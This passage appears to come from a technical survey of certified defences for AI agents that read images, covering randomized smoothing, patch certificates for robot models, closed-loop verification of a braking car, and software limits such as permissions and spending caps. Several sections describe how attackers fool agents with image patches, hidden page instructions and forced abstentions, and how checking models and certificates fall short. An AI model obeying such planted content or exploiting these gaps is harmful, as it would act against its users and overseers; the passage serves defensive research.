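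These certificates assume one patch of limited size and don't cover faint changes spread across the image. The patch that made desktop agents run damaging commands would fill about 17% of a full-HD screen, far more than the certified sizes. If a patch covers the only price on a page, no arrangement of masks can recover the price.

### Certificates from the structure of the data

Pal and colleagues derive certificates from the localised structure of the data, assuming that the images of each class lie near a flat subspace with few dimensions. Their classifier represents an input as a combination of training images, and the predicted class stays the same throughout a region whose edges depend on selected training images.

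A simpler rule shows why such a region can extend much further than a ball. Suppose one class lies on the first axis of a three-dimensional space and another on the second, and a classifier picks the nearer axis. A point at distance 1 along the first axis is 0.71 from the decision boundary, so no ℓ2 certificate for it can exceed 0.71. But a change of any size along the third axis adds the same amount to the point's squared distance from each of the other two axes, so it never changes the classifier's answer.

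On MNIST digits, Pal and colleagues found that their method and smoothing each certified some changes the other couldn't, so they combined the two. Handwritten digits fit the method's assumption of flat subspaces much better than screenshots do, since adding a window or a line of text to a screen isn't a small movement within such a subspace.

### Which certificates reach today's agents

Smoothing takes a vote over labels, but a vision-language model writes text, and its answers to two noisy copies of a picture may have the same meaning but different wording. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate classifier, called an oracle, to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. The certificate then covers the class of the answer, provided the oracle's error rate has a known limit. If the oracle classifies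 the answers to 99% of noisy copies as harmless but errs on up to 1%, the true share could be as low as 98%, which lowers the certified radius at σ = 0.5 from 1.16 to 1.03.

They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies are enough with little loss. The loss is larger for the biggest radii. Even if all the copies agree, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ with 99.9% confidence, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000 copies.

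An oracle could sort an agent's outputs into those that click "Delete" and those that don't. This would certify a single step, but only if the agent can still read the screen through the noise. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that certificates fit the perception parts of these models best, and that certifying the whole path from image to written answer remains difficult.

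Researchers have also begun to extend bound-based proofs to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to carry certificates about attention through the layers of small, text-only models such as BERT-tiny and GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. One of its rules relies on each layer rescaling its values to a standard size, which stops the bounds from growing endlessly with depth. In a layer of 768 values, however, the rule still allows any one value to be up to 27.7 times the typical size.

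*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends patch certificates to robots by adapting the mask method to four vision-language-action models. Robot movements are continuous, so two masked images rarely produce exactly the same movement. CertVLA therefore sets a tolerance based on how much the movements differ on runs without an attack. It accepts a movement computed with one mask only if adding any other mask changes it by less than the tolerance. A run counts as certified if every decision passes this test and the robot completes the task.

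| Model, under patch attack in simulation | Tasks completed with the defence | Completed and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

On a real robot arm, a patch cut π0.5's success rate from nine trials in ten to four in ten. The defence raised it to six in ten, and three of those six successes were certified.

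The certificate means that each movement was close to one the model would have made with the patch hidden. It doesn't prove that the task will succeed, because it doesn't check that every sequence of movements within the tolerance completes the task. The certificate also holds only if the patch stays within the certified size in every camera view, and the patch may look larger than that when a wrist camera gets very close to it.

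The certified rates are also surprisingly high. Lu, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance so that up to half of the runs without an attack could fail the test. If test runs resembled the calibration runs, about half should have failed, but up to 98% passed in some groups of tasks even under attack. The two sets of runs must have differed. The guarantee for a run that passes doesn't depend on the two sets being similar, but the rates may not carry over to other settings.

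### From one step to a whole task

If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

An attacker makes this worse by choosing which step to attack. If 99% of an agent's screens have certificates, an attacker who controls a web page can wait for an uncertified screen or design the page to produce one. Current coverage is far below 99%. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% for a radius of 1, and at that rate the chance that ten unrelated images would all be certified is about one in 21,000.

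A certificate on total reward avoids multiplying the risks of separate steps. Reward here means the score an agent earns over a whole task. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add noise to everything the agent observes and measure how often it reaches a given score. The difficulty is that the attacker can adapt each change to what has already happened. They proved that the smoothing formula still holds. If the agent reaches the score with probability p without an attack, it does so with probability at least

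Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

when the changes to all observations together have an ℓ2 size of at most B.

With p = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and B = 0.5, the agent still reaches the score at least 91% of the time. But B is the attacker's total budget for the whole run. Split evenly over 100 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a change of just 0.03 grey levels per value. The experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games such as Pong. Applying the guarantee to a desktop agent would also require choosing a score that counts a copied private key as a failure, even when the agent has finished the user's task.

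### Proving that a camera-controlled car stops

Closed-loop verification checks the whole cycle from camera to controller to movement and back. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applied it to a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel picture, and another decides how hard to brake, 20 times a second.

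No formula describes everything a camera can see, so the researchers replaced the camera with an image generator. Its inputs are the car's distance and speed and a few numbers that control how the scene looks. The verifier then has to check only those inputs, not every possible combination of over 1,000 pixel values.

They divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells. For grey pictures, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Most of the failures are weak evidence against the controller, because the model's braking limits make a collision unavoidable from about 32% of the starting conditions.

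For colour pictures, 550 GPU-hours of verification proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 unsettled. This result uses a convolutional network to estimate distance, because the original attention network was harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, 120 cells could be verified with the convolutional network but only ten with the attention network, although the attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

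Akinwande and colleagues' proofs hold for generated pictures, but they have not proved that a real camera behaves the same way. Their most complete proof, for grey pictures, uses a less faithful model of the camera than their newer colour generator. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical, the grey generator scored only 0.449 against the simulator's own pictures, while the colour generator scored 0.823.

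The proofs also don't cover attacks. The generator produces ordinary scenes under varying conditions, so a sticker on the obstacle or a small change to every pixel lies outside the guarantee. Limiting how pictures can vary makes the calculation possible, but an attacker doesn't have to respect those limits.

### Limits that hold even when the agent misreads

Some guarantees don't depend on the model seeing correctly. If the operating system denies an agent permission to delete files, no picture can make the agent delete them, unless the attacker also breaks the operating system. A shopping agent with a £50 limit on its total spending, rather than on each purchase, can't lose more than £50. But it can still buy the wrong product, as agents did in the browser study by Han, Li and colleagues.

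Asking a person to confirm an action can catch such mistakes if the confirmation page shows the real order, but not if it shows the agent's own description, which may repeat the error. People who confirm dozens of harmless actions a day may also stop reading the pages, so confirmation works best for rare, high-stakes actions.

Replacing the person with another model is cheaper but gives weaker protection. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) tested a language model that compared each proposed action with the user's instruction and blocked those that seemed inconsistent or risky. This protected the agent only moderately, caused delays and made the agent somewhat less useful. A similar check had no effect in the browser study.

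The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says that browser agents must distinguish a page's content from instructions hidden in it. A developer can enforce part of this distinction by using two models. One plans the task from the user's request without seeing the page, and the other reads the page but can return only data, such as a price or a date. A hidden command to send an email then cannot reach the email program. But an altered image can still make the second model report the wrong price, and the first will act on it.

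A separate controller that receives no images can limit a robot's speed and force. The kinetic energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. The slower arm is much less likely to hurt a person, whatever the camera shows. But it can still pour the wrong liquid into a cup or cut someone with a knife, which takes little force.

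An independent sensor can catch a camera's errors. If an attack fools a camera 10% of the time and a laser distance sensor 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, it fools both only 1% of the time. The errors are no longer independent if an attacker designs one object to fool both sensors. The protection also depends on how the car combines the sensors. If it brakes when either one detects an obstacle, an attacker will find it harder to cause a collision but easier to stop the car with a false alarm.

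### When the agent can refuse to act

An agent can also stop when it is unsure. With smoothing, the natural rule is to abstain when the vote is too close. On unattacked images, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained 12% of the time when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, and 1% of the time when it used 10,000.

An attacker can force the classifier to abstain without making it give a wrong answer. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation of at least 1.16 to change the majority answer. With 100 noisy copies, a perturbation of about 0.95 can make the vote so close that the classifier abstains about half the time. Using more copies narrows the gap between these two perturbation sizes but doesn't close it.

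Whether abstention is safe depends on what happens when the agent doesn't act. A web agent can leave a form unsent, and a robot arm over a table can usually stop, but a car in fast traffic can't safely do nothing. And if an attacker can stop a warehouse robot with a poster, the owner may switch off the safety rule to keep the warehouse running. When no movement passes its test, CertVLA carries out the best available one without a certificate rather than stopping, which is why the real robot completed six tasks but only three with certificates.

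### The dispute over provable safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general way to get such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The braking study, which shares an author (Barrett) with this paper, is a small example of the approach.

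Specifying what to prove is a serious problem for vision. The output should stay the same whenever the meaning of the picture does, but there is no formal definition of which pixel changes preserve meaning. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball is a poor substitute because it can include a change that adds a minus sign to a bank balance, which should alter the output, and exclude one that adds a sticker to a table, which shouldn't. Even a perfect proof about the ball therefore covers the wrong set of changes.

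A specification doesn't have to mention pixels. It can precisely state the outcome that matters, such as "the car stops before the obstacle." But proving that the car will do this requires a model of the world that includes every picture the camera might receive, with every sticker and screen an attacker might put in front of it. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, because the proofs apply only to models of it.

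The objection is much weaker where people built the environment. File permissions and payment limits have exact definitions in software, so proving that an agent can't exceed them doesn't require a model of what its images mean. The disagreement is sharpest over tasks such as driving or cooking, where the harm depends on what is actually in front of the camera.

### What the impossibility theorems forbid

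Where their assumptions hold, the impossibility theorems limit certificates as well as classifiers, because nobody can prove robustness that doesn't exist. Conversely, a certificate can show that an assumption fails. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 12% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 3. If the 500 test images were representative, the corrected cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues then implies that at least one class has a peak density U above four trillion. Unlike the volume estimates for image classes, this calculation doesn't require measuring how the photographs vary in every direction.

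The theorems don't cover patch attacks, so they don't rule out certificates against such attacks. They also don't apply to permissions, spending limits or speed limits, which don't depend on how a classifier divides up the space of images.

Abstention is of limited use when nearly every input lies close to a border between labels. A classifier can avoid being tricked into a wrong answer by answering only when the input is far from any border, but it would then have to abstain on nearly every input.

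*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) proves a limit specifically for vision-language-action models. It measures capability and robustness as amounts of information and shows that the task and the attacker together limit their total. For current models, this limit is about 1,000 nats too loose (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By comparison, an entire OpenVLA action carries at most 39 nats, because it consists of seven numbers, each chosen from 256 possible values. The limit therefore doesn't prevent anyone from making today's robots both more capable and more robust.
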